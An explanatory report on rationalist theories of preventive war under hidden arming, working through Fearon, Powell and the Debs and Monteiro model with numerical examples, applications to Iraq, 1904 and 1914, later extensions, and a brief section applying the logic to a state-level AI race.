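# Hidden investment in capability and preventive conflict, from Iraq to the AI race

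## Why a hidden change in power could lead to war

On 17 March 2003 President George W. Bush told Americans that intelligence "leaves no doubt" that Iraq was still hiding weapons of mass destruction, as PBS NewsHour reported in *President Bush Tells Saddam, Sons to Leave Iraq Or Face War* (2003). Three days later a US-led coalition invaded to stop Iraq's suspected weapons programme. In October 2004 Charles Duelfer, who led the search for weapons after the invasion, told a Senate committee that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that inspectors had found "no evidence" that it had restarted, according to RFE/RL, a US-funded broadcaster.

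*Preventive War* (Levy) defines a preventive war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in the distribution of power between two states. The term covers a limited strike on a reactor as well as a full invasion. A preventive war is mistaken when the state under attack was not arming. Most explanations of the Iraq war attribute the mistake to bias in Washington or self-delusion in Baghdad. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) argues instead that a government that reasons correctly may attack a country that is not arming, because it cannot see whether the country is arming. This argument builds on an older question about why governments that weigh the losses from war fight at all.

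### The bargaining puzzle

Governments know before a war that it will take lives and money. The two sides could have avoided those losses by agreeing beforehand to whatever result the fighting produces, such as a new border or a division of oil revenue. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, treated their failure to do so as the central puzzle about war. He accepted that some leaders misjudge, and that others enjoy the gains of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses. But he set those cases aside and asked why two clear-headed governments, each acting for its country as a whole, would fight instead of settling.

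In his illustration, two sides have $100 to divide. Either can go to war, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side, and neither should accept less than that in a negotiation. Any split that gives each side more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The bargaining range for one side's share therefore runs from $30 to $70, and its width of $40 equals the total cost of war to the two sides.

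The general version replaces the dollars with shares of whatever is in dispute. Side A would win a war with probability p, and fighting would cost the two sides cA and cB. A prefers any share above p − cA to fighting, and B prefers to fight only if A's share would exceed p + cB. As long as war costs either side anything, both sides prefer a settlement that gives A a share between those two limits.

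This result shows that several familiar explanations of war are insufficient. A government may expect to gain more from a war than it will lose, but that doesn't explain why it fights, because a settlement could give it the same gain without the losses. The absence of a world government to forbid war makes fighting possible, but doesn't explain why anyone would choose it over a less destructive way to divide what is in dispute.

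The result assumes that there is one true probability of victory, even if nobody knows it, that leaders do not enjoy gambling for its own sake, and that the prize is divisible. Fearon allowed that a prize such as a throne might in principle leave no room for compromise, but he doubted that this happened often. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and denied that indivisibility explains anything by itself. Two claimants to a throne could draw lots, with odds that match their chances in a war, and both would avoid the losses of fighting. The obstacle is that the loser may refuse to accept the outcome of the draw. Powell concluded that only information problems and commitment problems remain as explanations.

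### What the sides do not know about each other

Suppose each side in the $100 example is sure it would win. Each would then expect war to be worth $80, and no division of $100 can give both sides $80. Disagreement about strength can therefore eliminate the bargaining range, or appear to.

Two rational governments that reach different estimates must be working from different facts, so it remains to be explained why they don't share them. Fearon argues that each has good reason to withhold its facts or lie about them. A government that wants better terms will exaggerate its strength and its willingness to fight, while one that relies on surprise will conceal its strength. Statements alone are not evidence of resolve, because a bluffer would say the same things as an honest government. Costly acts are better evidence. A bluffer may be unwilling to mobilise an army, so mobilisation is some evidence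 of resolve, but it also brings war closer.

The war between Russia and Japan in 1904 shows how hard it can be for a state to convince a rival of its strength. Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan's intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform had improved their own army. If the Russians had believed all this, they might have made the concessions over Korea and Manchuria that Japan was asking for. But they had no reason to take Japan's word about the quality of its troops, and explaining how it planned to win would have made Japan's victory less likely.

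Two sides that agree about their relative strength can still end up at war if one side, A, does not know how much the other, B, would suffer from it. A has to choose between a modest demand that B will surely accept and a larger one that B may resist. Unless A would suffer greatly from a war, its best choice usually carries some risk of war.

### Promises that will not hold

Commitment problems, which arise when power is about to shift, can cause a war even between two sides that have no secrets from each other.

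Powell's model can be illustrated by making the $100 a yearly payment and assuming that a war would permanently destroy a fifth of it. This year each side has an even chance of winning a war, but from next year one side's chance rises to 80 per cent. If the declining side fights now, it can expect half of the remaining $80, or $40 a year. If it waits, its rival can expect $64 a year from a war (80 per cent of $80) and will settle for no less, which leaves the declining side $36 a year. The rising side can offer up to the entire $100 in the first year. That would give the declining side a one-time gain of $60 over fighting, but losing $4 in every later year would cancel it after fifteen years. A declining side that looks further ahead than that will attack.

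Both sides would prefer a permanent even split, with $50 a year each, to this war. The rising side would promise that split today, but next year it will be strong enough to insist on $64, and no court can enforce the promise. The declining side knows this, so the promise helps neither side.

In Powell's general condition, bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains to be shared once each side has as much as it could secure by fighting. For sides that care about the distant future almost as much as the present, this reduces to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the increase in the rising side's chance of victory and d is the fraction that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth, the increase has to exceed 25 percentage points; in the example it is 30. Researchers describe the dangerous shifts as large *and* rapid because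 the same total change spread over many years need not cause a war, since the two sides can revise their terms a little at a time.

In Fearon's account, a declining state may strike first because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it does not expect the rival to attack. German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of Russian military power. That growth could hurt Germany without an invasion, because a stronger Russia could press harder in the Balkans, where Germany's ally Austria-Hungary was vulnerable. Russian leaders might have wished to promise restraint, but in Fearon's view such a deal was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He does not think this fear caused the war by itself, only that it made German leaders more willing to risk one.

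A standing objection to this account is that secrets and broken promises are permanent features of international politics, but wars are rare. Fearon conceded the point, and replied that one has to know how a mechanism works before asking what triggers it in some cases and not others. One possible trigger is the size of a power shift relative to the cost of fighting. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to his article, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is close to explaining why a tossed coin landed on heads. On that view, a model of this kind can help identify what makes war more likely, but should not be expected to predict one.

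### Attacks, shifts and secrets

People often confuse preventive and pre-emptive attacks in public debate. A pre-emptive attack responds to an attack that the other side seems about to launch, while a preventive attack is aimed at a danger that may be years away. Fearon compares pre-emption to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the original $100 example, suppose that whoever attacks first wins three times in four. Attacking is then worth $75 − $20 = $55 to either side, and no split of $100 can give both of them $55. The advantage of going first can therefore lead to war even if neither side will grow stronger later. Fearon judged the preventive motive to be the more common of the two in history.

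In the models of preventive war described so far, the shift in power is exogenous, meaning that one side grows stronger as a matter of course, perhaps because its economy is growing faster. A shift can also be endogenous, meaning that it results from a side's own decision to invest in new capability. Kocher's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* contrasts Japan and Germany in the 1980s with Iran. The Japanese and German economies were rising fast relative to the American one, but neither country chose to build a powerful military or a nuclear weapon, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. (Both were American allies, so the comparison is imperfect.) Iran has not been gaining on the United States economically, yet Kocher argues that a decision to build a nuclear weapon would make it safe from an American invasion for the first time. Debs and Monteiro complain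 that older theory treats power shifts as things that "just happen" and so explains little about a government that is deciding whether to arm. The distinction matters because a threat can change a government's decision to arm but can do much less about its rate of economic growth.

Finally, a secret may concern what a rival is like, which game theorists call hidden type, or what it has done, which they call hidden action. The quality of the Japanese army in 1904 was a matter of hidden type, as is a government's willingness to bear losses. Whether a country has started to build a bomb is a matter of hidden action. A rival's type can be a poor guide to its actions. The Iraq Survey Group, the team that Duelfer led, judged that Saddam Hussein wanted to recreate his weapons capability once sanctions ended, although the capability itself had not survived 1991. Hidden action is also harder to reason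 about because, unlike type, it depends on what others are expected to do. A rival's choice to arm depends on whether it expects to be caught and attacked, and the decision to attack depends on how likely it seems that the rival has armed.

### Why delay matters

New military capability takes time to build. Kocher notes that a state that decides to build nuclear weapons may spend many years developing the necessary industry and expertise before it has a weapon to deploy. In this report, that state is the target, and the state that may attack it is the deterrer. During those years, the target has spent money without becoming stronger, while the deterrer still has its old advantage and can destroy the unfinished program. If weapons appeared as soon as a government decided to build them, the deterrer would have no chance to prevent them.

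An investment in capability takes time to pay off, and the deterrer can use that time to attack or to threaten an attack. A target that expects to lose its investment before it pays off has no reason to begin. Kocher's example is a Chinese navy able to operate across the world's oceans. Building one would take decades and be hard to hide, so he expected the United States to be well placed to deter the attempt.

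All of this assumes that the deterrer can see what the target is doing. If the target can hide its work until the capability is finished, the deterrer will find out only when attacking is far more dangerous. A deterrer that understands this cannot be reassured by a lack of evidence, because the target may already have started, and if the deterrer waits for proof it may wait too long.

The target's own statements do not help much. Iran has steadily maintained that its nuclear programme is peaceful but, as Kocher points out, it would say the same if the programme were not. A target with no programme has the same problem, because its honest denial sounds just like a false one. This information problem is also a commitment problem. In the older models, the rising side cannot credibly promise to be moderate once it is strong. In Debs and Monteiro's account, the target cannot credibly promise not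 to arm in secret, so a rival may attack it even when it does not intend to arm.

### The same question about AI

Governments and researchers now ask whether AI could create this kind of danger. Advanced AI depends on large numbers of specialised chips and on training runs, the long computations that produce a model. Outsiders may see a data centre being built but learn little about what its chips are computing. Research inside a company is even harder to observe, especially if AI systems do much of the work of designing their successors. A government that expected this work to give a rival a decisive military or economic advantage might feel the same pressure as one that suspected a rival of building a bomb, with less idea of how long it had before the advantage arrived. The investment may also come from a private company whose own government sees only part of what it does.

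## A formal model of hidden arming

Debs and Monteiro used a two-player, two-period game to work out when a rational government would attack a rival that it only suspects of arming. They built the game around the decision to arm because, they argue, most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment.

### The order of moves

The target and the deterrer divide a prize worth 1 in each period. The target moves first and secretly decides whether to invest in new capability, at a cost k. The deterrer then receives a signal. If the target has invested, the deterrer gets clear evidence of it with probability p, the detection probability. Otherwise the signal is unclear, so an unclear signal can come from a target that has not invested or from one that has invested undetected.

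The deterrer now either attacks or offers the target a share of the first period's prize. The target accepts any share worth at least what it could win by fighting at its present strength, so the deterrer offers exactly that and keeps the rest. An attack destroys the investment. If the deterrer does not attack, the investment matures, and in the second period the deterrer has to offer whatever the target could win by fighting at its new strength.

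Let w₀ be what the target could win by fighting now, w₁ what it could win once armed, and δ the weight that both sides give to the second period relative to the first. The target gains E = δ(w₁ − w₀) from arming, and the deterrer loses the same amount. If the deterrer would get d from a war in the first period, preventive war destroys C = 1 − w₀ − d of the prize.

Suppose the target could win 30 per cent of the prize now and 80 per cent once armed, the second period counts for 80 per cent as much as the first, and the deterrer would get half the prize from a war. Then E = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 and C = 1 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.2. The deterrer expects 1.26 over the two periods from peace with an unarmed target, 1.06 from an attack, and 0.86 from peace with a target that is arming. It would like to attack only a target that is arming, but after an unclear signal it doesn't know whether the target is doing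 so.

The deterrer bears the whole loss from the war. It never offers the target more than the target could get by fighting, so an unarmed target receives 0.54 over the two periods whether or not it is attacked.

### When threats keep the peace

Two simple cases end in peace. If E is smaller than k, arming costs the target more than it gains, so it doesn't arm and the deterrer has nothing to prevent. If E is smaller than C, the deterrer would lose more by fighting than by letting the target grow stronger, so it never attacks, and the target arms and grows stronger whenever E exceeds k.

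The dangerous case is when E exceeds both C and k, as in the example if investing costs 0.05. The target then wants the capability, and the deterrer would rather fight than let the target have it. But unlike the rising side in Powell's model, the target can choose not to cause the shift in power. If p is 1, the deterrer sees every investment, so a target that arms spends k, loses the investment in the attack, and ends up 0.05 worse off than if it had done nothing. The target therefore doesn't arm, and the deterrer never has to carry out its threat.

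Detection can fall somewhat short of certainty without upsetting this result. Suppose the deterrer attacks only on clear evidence. A target that arms then escapes notice with probability 1 − p and gains E, so on average it gains (1 − p)E and pays k. It stays unarmed, and peace holds, if

(1 − p)E ≤ k.

This requires p to be at least 1 − k/E, so the required detection probability rises with the value of the capability relative to its cost. With E = 0.4 and k = 0.05, the capability is worth eight times its cost, and p must be at least 0.875. For a capability worth a hundred times its cost, p must be at least 0.99. C does not appear in the condition. Once clear evidence of arming is certain to trigger an attack, lowering the cost of war does nothing more to deter a target that expects to go unnoticed.

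### Why neither side can settle on a plan

When detection is weaker than this, the game has an equilibrium only in mixed strategies, in which each side is uncertain what the other will do. If the target were sure to arm, the deterrer would attack after every signal, and arming would be a waste of money. If the target were sure not to arm, the deterrer would ignore unclear signals, and the target could then gain by arming in secret. In equilibrium, the target arms with probability q, and after an unclear signal the deterrer keeps the peace with probability r.

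These probabilities have to leave each side indifferent between its options, since a side that strictly preferred one option would simply take it. Consider the target. If it does not arm, it gets the same amount whatever the deterrer does. If it arms, it pays k and gains E only if it escapes detection and the deterrer then chooses peace, which happens with probability (1 − p)r. Setting the expected gain equal to the cost gives (1 − p)rE = k, or

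r = k / ((1 − p)E).

For the deterrer, everything turns on how suspicious it should be after an unclear signal. The signal is unclear with probability 1 − qp, and with probability q(1 − p) it is unclear because the deterrer has missed a real investment. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the target is arming is therefore q(1 − p)/(1 − qp). An attack costs the deterrer C for certain and saves it E if the target is arming, so the two options are equally good when this chance equals C/E. Solving for q gives

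q = 1 / (p + (1 − p)E/C).

Each side's cost (k for the target, C for the deterrer) affects only the other side's behaviour, as is typical of games in mixed strategies. In a game between drivers and traffic police, a heavier fine for speeding can reduce how often the police patrol without changing how much drivers speed. Similarly, if sanctions doubled the cost of arming from 0.05 to 0.1 while p was 0.5, the target would arm as often as before, but the deterrer would keep the peace after an unclear signal half the time instead of a quarter.

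### Sixty suspects

With E = 0.4, C = 0.2, k = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the formulas give q = 2/3 and r = 1/4. Among sixty separate pairs of countries in this position, the target arms in forty. The deterrer catches twenty of the forty and attacks them. That leaves forty unclear signals, half from targets that are arming and half from targets that are not. The deterrer attacks after thirty of these signals, fifteen from each group. Fifty of the sixty pairs therefore go to war, a probability of 5/6, and fifteen of those wars, or 30 per cent, are mistaken.

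Nobody in these sixty pairs has misread the evidence or deceived themselves. Game Theory 101's lecture page *The Iraq War* notes that the same argument can explain the invasion only if the United States really lacked good enough intelligence.

If the cost of war is halved to 0.1, the deterrer still keeps the peace after a quarter of unclear signals, because r does not depend on C. But the target arms only 40 per cent of the time, because its opponent needs less suspicion to fight. The probability of war falls slightly, from 0.83 to 0.80. Because the target arms less often, the share of wars that are mistaken rises from 30 to 56 per cent, and attacks on innocent targets rise from 25 to 45 per cent of all cases.

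### Better intelligence and more arming

The table keeps C at 0.2 and varies only the detection probability.

| Detection probability p | Target arms (q) | Peace after an unclear signal (r) | War | Share of wars that are mistaken | Target ends up armed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 50% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 25% | 83% | 30% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 83% | 62.5% | 79% | 8% | 10% |
| just below 0.875 | 89% | almost 100% | 78% | almost 0% | 11% |
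| 0.875 or more | 0% | 100% | 0% | – | 0% |

Debs and Monteiro prove that better information makes war possible under fewer conditions, makes it less likely where it is still possible, and reduces the share of wars that are mistaken. The table is consistent with all three results. However, the probability of war falls only slightly until p reaches the threshold. Raising p from zero to just below 0.875 lowers the probability by about ten percentage points, and a tiny further increase removes the remaining 78 points.

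In discussing their model, Debs and Monteiro also describe militarization as less likely when information improves. That is true when comparing the two sides of the threshold, since q is zero above it. Below the threshold, however, their formula implies that q increases with p, because E/C is greater than 1 and the denominator p + (1 − p)E/C therefore shrinks as p grows. There, q rises from 50 per cent to 89 per cent before it drops to zero.

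Better detection leads the target to arm more often because the deterrer must be indifferent between attacking and holding back after an unclear signal. In the example, it is indifferent only if it puts the chance that the target has armed at exactly 50 per cent, whatever p is. As detection improves, an unclear signal becomes better evidence of innocence, so that chance stays at 50 per cent only if the target arms more often to begin with. The deterrer also has less need to attack on suspicion, because it detects more of the targets that arm, and this restraint makes arming worth trying. Even the chance that the target completes its programme rises, from 6 to 11 per cent.

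Below the threshold, better intelligence does not make the deterrer better off either. The deterrer attacks after clear evidence and is indifferent about attacking after an unclear signal, so its average payoff is the same as if it attacked every time, 1.06 in the example. With p at 0.875, it gets 1.26. A government in this position would have little reason to pay for better intelligence unless the improvement were large enough to cross the threshold.

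No real government knows its own detection probability to within half a percentage point, so the sudden drop from 78 per cent to zero should not be taken as a forecast. The direction of the effects can carry over to real cases, as can the warning that more arming can accompany better intelligence.

### Wars that have to be repeated

A two-period model is too short to show how long an attack delays arming. Bombing a reactor may delay a programme by a few years, while an invasion that replaces the government may end it for decades. Debs and Monteiro therefore also analysed a version with no final period. The target can try to arm in any period, and once it succeeds it keeps the new capability for good. A preventive war prevents it from trying for N periods, where N is the effectiveness of preventive war.

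The gain from arming is now permanent, so E is the present value of the whole stream of gains, δ(w₁ − w₀)/(1 − δ). The condition for peace through detection is still (1 − p)E ≤ k, but permanent prevention now takes repeated wars. A deterrer that fights every time the target regains its opportunity loses C now, again N + 1 periods later, and so on, for a total of C/(1 − δ^(N+1)). If each period counts for 90 per cent as much as the one before and an attack removes the opportunity for five periods, this total is 2.1 times the loss from a single war. If E is less than the total, the deterrer may lose less by letting the target arm.

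When E lies between the cost of one war and the cost of repeated wars, the outcome can depend as much on the deterrer's expectations as on costs. If the deterrer expects the target not to try again, it will punish a single detected attempt to arm, and with good enough detection that threat keeps the target unarmed. If it expects an attempt at every opportunity, war is not worthwhile, and the target arms unopposed. With good detection, both outcomes are equilibria of the same game.

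War becomes possible again when E exceeds the cost of repeated prevention and detection is too weak. The chance of peace after an unclear signal keeps its old formula, and the chance of arming becomes

q = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/(1 − δ)) × (E(1 − δ^(N+1))/C − 1)).

This example keeps the earlier values, E = 0.4, C = 0.2, k = 0.05 and p = 0.5, and each period counts for half as much as the one before, as it might if a period lasted many years. If a war is effective for one period, the results happen to match those of the two-period game. The target arms two-thirds of the time, war has a probability of 83 per cent whenever the target is able to arm, and 30 per cent of wars are mistaken. If a war is effective for three periods, these figures are 53, 82 and 43 per cent. If it is effective permanently, they are 50, 81 and 46 per cent.

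More effective wars are more often mistaken because the deterrer is willing to start them on weaker suspicion. An attack now frees it from worrying about hidden arming for several periods, while peace with an innocent target only postpones that worry to the next period. In the example, the deterrer is willing to fight at 50 per cent suspicion when a war's effect lasts one period and at 36 per cent when it lasts three. The target knows this and arms less often, so a larger share of attacks fall on a target that was not arming.

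Effective weapons of prevention can make war more or less likely. A higher N makes war less likely where it was already possible, but it also makes war possible in new situations, because a deterrer that once tolerated arming may now find an attack worth its cost. The model also treats N and C as independent, although an invasion usually lasts longer and costs more than an air strike.

### Why patience may not help

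Debs and Monteiro show that cooperation between the deterrer and the target can fail however patient the two sides are. To cooperate, the deterrer would give the target a little more in every period, and the target would stay unarmed. In many repeated games, by contrast, players who care enough about the future can cooperate, because each is afraid of losing the benefits of later cooperation.

In the last example, the target would need an extra 0.1 of the prize in every period to give up arming. The deterrer will offer at most 0.067 if a war is effective for one period and at most 0.053 if it is effective for three, so the arrangement fails in both cases.

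Greater patience raises the concession the target requires, because the capability would benefit it forever and it now cares more about the distant future. The deterrer also cares more about the future, but it would have to make the concession in every period, whereas it can spread the cost of a war over N + 1 periods. As both sides become perfectly patient, the concession the target requires approaches (1 − p)(w₁ − w₀) per period, and the most the deterrer will concede approaches C/(N + 1). With the same numbers, the target would require 0.2 and the deterrer would concede at most 0.1 or 0.05. An effective war therefore makes the target harder to buy off.

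### False alarms

In this model, clear evidence is always true, so every mistaken war follows from a lack of evidence and none from a forged document or a misread photograph. In practice, intelligence can both miss real arming and falsely indicate it.

Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Attacking the unknown weapons of a potential bomb builder*, analysed a closely related game that allows for this. An intelligence system reports either "bomb" or "no bomb", and it is equally likely to be right whether or not a bomb exists. The attacker wants to destroy any bomb and avoid striking an innocent country, but it would rather suffer the embarrassment of a needless attack than leave a bomb in place. The two sides do not bargain. The target can prove its innocence by opening its facilities, but only it knows how much it would lose by doing so, and some targets would rather be attacked than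 open up.

When the target wants a bomb badly enough, the attacker's behaviour depends on how accurate its intelligence system is. With poor intelligence, it strikes after every alarm and sometimes even after a report of "no bomb". With good intelligence, it never strikes after such a report and sometimes holds back after an alarm. Holding back is rational because a target that knows it is closely watched seldom builds, so an alarm is quite likely to be false. With the payoffs in Jelnov and colleagues' numerical example, an attacker with good intelligence is only 53 per cent sure after an alarm that there is a bomb, however accurate its system is.

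In their formulas, too, arming can rise with better intelligence before it falls. With the same payoffs, a target that keeps its facilities closed builds with a probability of 63 per cent when the system is 60 per cent accurate, 82 per cent when it is 80 per cent accurate and 11 per cent when it is 90 per cent accurate. The probability then keeps falling but reaches zero only when intelligence is perfect. The pattern in the formula of Debs and Monteiro therefore does not depend on the assumption that evidence of arming is never false.

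Debs and Monteiro's result that better information makes a smaller *share* of wars mistaken depends on the assumption that false alarms never happen. With false alarms, at 80 per cent accuracy, the attacker strikes a closed target about 81 per cent of the time, and roughly one strike in nine is mistaken. At 90 per cent accuracy it strikes only 18 per cent of the time, but almost half of those strikes are mistaken. Improving the intelligence further shrinks the total number of mistaken attacks towards zero but leaves their share unchanged, because every attack follows an alarm and alarms remain equally unreliable.

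The two models also differ on who gains from better intelligence. In Debs and Monteiro's model, the target does equally well whether or not there is a war. In the version with false alarms, an attack hurts an innocent target, and both sides do at least as well when intelligence is more accurate. Jelnov and colleagues draw the surprising conclusion that the target might benefit from leaking information to the country spying on it.

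### Attacks that fail, and other simplifications

In the two-period game, an attack always destroys the investment. Suppose instead that one attack in five leaves the programme intact. A target that arms and is certain to be attacked can then expect 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, which is more than the 0.05 cost of arming, so it will arm even if the deterrer sees everything. The deterrer still prefers to attack, because an attack costs 0.2 and prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. War is then certain, although the deterrer never attacks a target that has not armed. Full observability prevents war only if attacks are also reliable enough to make arming unprofitable, which in this example means that they fail no more than one time in eight. Attacks on programmes that a government can disperse, bury or copy may fail more often than that.

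Both sides are also assumed to know every parameter. The target has to know what war would cost its opponent and how closely the deterrer is watching, which the deterrer normally keeps secret. A target that underestimates p may arm when in equilibrium it would not, and be caught. A deterrer that overestimates E may attack when it should have waited. The only uncertainty in the game is about hidden action, so the game leaves out governments with unusual aims or an unusual tolerance for loss.

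The detection probability is also fixed. In practice, a target can spend money on concealment and a deterrer can spend it on satellites and spies, and each will spend more if the other does. Jelnov and colleagues point out that the intelligence system in their model is a machine, not a human assessor. The same is true of the signal here, so neither model accounts for analysts who interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what a minister wants to hear.

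Finally, the model has only one suspect and one deterrer. A country that faces several suspects might attack one as a warning to the others, or hold back because it cannot fight several wars. If several countries feel threatened by the same programme, each may wait for another to take on the burden of attacking.

### Can a government go to war at random?

An obvious objection to an equilibrium in which a government attacks with 75 per cent probability is that cabinets don't decide on war by drawing lots. *Does "war in mixed strategies" make sense?* (2007), a blog post prompted by two papers presented at a political economy workshop, made this objection at length.

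One of the papers, by Ernesto Dal Bó and Robert Powell, models a government that alone knows how much wealth it controls and offers a share to a potential rebel. The rebel sometimes fights to keep the government honest. The post found this implausible because the rebel decides after receiving its share, when an uprising can bring it nothing more. Debs and Monteiro's deterrer can still gain by attacking. In the two-period example, an attack after an unclear signal has an even chance of stopping a real programme, which exactly offsets the losses from war. Still, a deterrer that is indifferent between attacking and not attacking has no reason of its own to attack three times in four rather than always or never.

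Massimo Morelli, who had written the other paper with Matthew Jackson, suggested imagining one central country that faces many adversaries. It would treat some harshly and others mildly, in the proportions that the equilibrium requires, much as in the sixty pairs above. According to the post's reply, the adversaries would watch how the central country treated the others and adjust their behaviour, so the original two-sided game would no longer describe the situation. The reply has force, because the sixty pairs would no longer help with the arithmetic if the same deterrer appeared in all of them.

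Part of the trouble may lie in the word "strategy". Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argued that theorists' use of the word does not match its usual meaning, a plan of action, and he discussed mixed strategies as one example. He held that an equilibrium strategy also describes the considerations that make a player's plan a good one, and that a good model represents a situation as the people in it perceive it. One can likewise read q as the deterrer's opinion of the target, and r as part of the target's opinion of the deterrer. A deterrer that thinks there is a two-in-three chance that the target is arming has a reason to take an unclear signal seriously, even if the target did not choose at random.

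The economist John Harsanyi gave this kind of reading a mathematical basis. His purification theorem, which Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* explains, concerns games in which each player has a little private information about its own payoffs. Each player has a definite best choice, but its opponent lacks that information and can only assign probabilities to the choice. As the privately known differences in payoffs become very small, these probabilities approach those of the mixed strategy.

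In the two-period example, suppose the deterrer's cost of war is between 0.19 and 0.21, depending on its leader's temper or its parliament's mood, and the target's cost of arming is between 0.045 and 0.055. Each side knows its own cost but not the other's. After an unclear signal, the deterrer attacks if its cost is below about 0.205, which happens 74 per cent of the time. The target arms if its cost is below about 0.052, which happens 68 per cent of the time. These frequencies are close to the 75 and 67 per cent of the original game, although neither government now acts at random or is indifferent between its options.

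This answers the complaint that governments do not roll dice, but it makes whether a particular war occurs depend on small private differences that the model leaves unexplained. The standard theorem also assumes that the two sides' private differences are independent, and it covers games in which each side chooses once much better than games with many periods, such as the version with repeated wars. The theorem also provides no evidence that real governments attack or arm at anything like the calculated rates. One invasion is compatible with a 75 per cent chance of attack and also with a 10 per cent chance, so testing the percentages would take many comparable cases.

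## Models with bluffing, concessions and inspections

Debs and Monteiro's game leaves out much of what governments do when they suspect each other. The target cannot bluff about weapons it lacks or open its factories to inspectors, and the deterrer cannot pay the target to stay unarmed or bomb only one building. Other theorists have added these options, and some of their conclusions contradict Debs and Monteiro's.

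### Where uncertainty about arms comes from

In the basic model, only the target has a secret. In *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) studied two states that begin with no secrets from each other and both invest in military capacity before they bargain. If the bargaining fails, they fight, and what each can expect from the war depends on both investments. Meirowitz and Sartori showed that in a large class of such models, the two states want to keep each other guessing about their strength, although this creates a risk of war.

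Jackson and Morelli (2007) explain the reasoning in *Strategic Militarization, Deterrence and Wars*. If some level of arms were certain to keep the peace, a state whose rival could not see its arms would save the money and rely on the rival believing it had armed. A sensible rival would expect this, so the belief could not last. In Fearon's account of 1904, Japan found it hard to communicate how good its existing army was, whereas here the states create the uncertainty themselves. Meirowitz and Sartori suggest that this is one reason governments spend so much on military secrecy and so often disagree about who is stronger.

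*Third Party Intervention and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) uses a version simple enough to calculate by hand. A challenger either arms in secret or stays weak. A leader then makes a single offer without knowing which the challenger chose, and the challenger accepts it or fights. Unlike Debs and Monteiro's deterrer, the leader cannot destroy an unfinished programme, because any new arms are ready before bargaining starts.

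Suppose an armed challenger could expect 0.3 of the prize from a war and a weak one 0.1, and a war against an armed challenger destroys 0.2 of the prize. The leader can offer 0.3, which any challenger accepts, or gamble by offering 0.1, which an armed challenger rejects. Compared with offering 0.3, the gamble gains the leader 0.2 if the challenger is weak and loses 0.2 if the challenger is armed, so the leader is indifferent when the challenger arms half the time. The challenger must also be indifferent between arming and staying weak, which requires the leader to gamble with probability k/0.2, where k is again the cost of arming. War occurs when the leader gambles and the challenger is armed, so its probability is k/0.4. This is 12.5 per cent if arming costs 0.05 and 25 per cent if it costs 0.1, and it approaches 50 per cent as the cost approaches 0.2. If arming costs more than 0.2, the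 challenger does not arm and there is no risk of war.

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a higher cost of arming makes war less likely. The target gains from arming only if the deterrer leaves its programme alone, so when arming costs more, the target is willing to arm only if peace is more likely. In the game of Meirowitz and colleagues, arms protect the challenger against a low offer, so when arming costs more, the challenger is willing to arm only if low offers are more likely, and low offers cause the wars. Their game also has no mistaken wars, since a weak challenger accepts any offer. Hidden arming leads to attacks on innocent targets only when the other side has a reason to strike before the weapons are ready.

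War can also break out between countries that see each other's arms perfectly. In the 2007 version of Jackson and Morelli's article, two countries choose their arms at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice when making its own, but each sees the other's arms before deciding whether to fight. Meirowitz and colleagues, however, group the article published in 2009 with models of imperfectly observed arms.

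If war is very costly in this model, there is permanent peace. If war costs very little, countries attack even an equal rival to avoid paying for arms forever. At intermediate costs, war eventually breaks out, and countries switch unpredictably among at least three levels of arms. A lightly armed "dove" never attacks but is sometimes attacked. A heavily armed "hawk" attacks doves. A country at an intermediate "deterrent" level has spent more than it needs against a dove, but enough to deter a hawk. Peace between equals is almost never stable, because either country could cut its spending slightly without becoming worth attacking.

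In Debs and Monteiro's game, perfect observation keeps the peace because the deterrer sees the investment in time to destroy it. In Jackson and Morelli's model, countries see each other's arms only when the arms are ready for use. Jackson and Morelli contrast their result with that of Powell's 1993 model, in which countries take turns arming. Each country can therefore respond to a level of arms that the other has already fixed, and war never occurs.

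Jackson and Morelli also examined what happens when the two countries can sometimes sign a binding settlement. A better chance of settlement makes peace more likely overall, but arms levels diverge and war becomes more likely when negotiation is unavailable. Both countries can even end up worse off, because each arms to strengthen its bargaining position. They found that the direction of these changes matched data on wars between 1816 and 2000, though many other things also changed over that period.

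### Why an unarmed state may refuse honest inspectors

In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008), an innocent country under suspicion can have reason to refuse inspectors, even though they never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. In the model, a small power may secretly try to acquire advanced weapons, and the attempt may fail. The small power then admits or refuses inspectors, and a big power decides whether to attack.

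The small power does not know whether the big power's leader is a dove, who would never attack, a hawk, who always would, or an opportunist, who would attack an unarmed country but not one that could hit back. The big power does not know whether the small power has weapons or whether its leader is "crazy", which in this model means likely to do something especially dangerous with them, such as sharing them with terrorists.

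The opportunist wants to attack only an unarmed target, unlike Debs and Monteiro's deterrer, who wants to fight only a target that is arming. If inspectors reveal everything, an unarmed small power is exposed to attack by every opportunist, so it always tries to arm. If it keeps inspectors out, opportunists have to consider that it may already have weapons, a form of protection that Baliga and Sjöström call "deterrence by doubt". A small power that does have weapons also keeps quiet about them, because a leader who displayed them might look crazy and provoke the attack they were meant to prevent.

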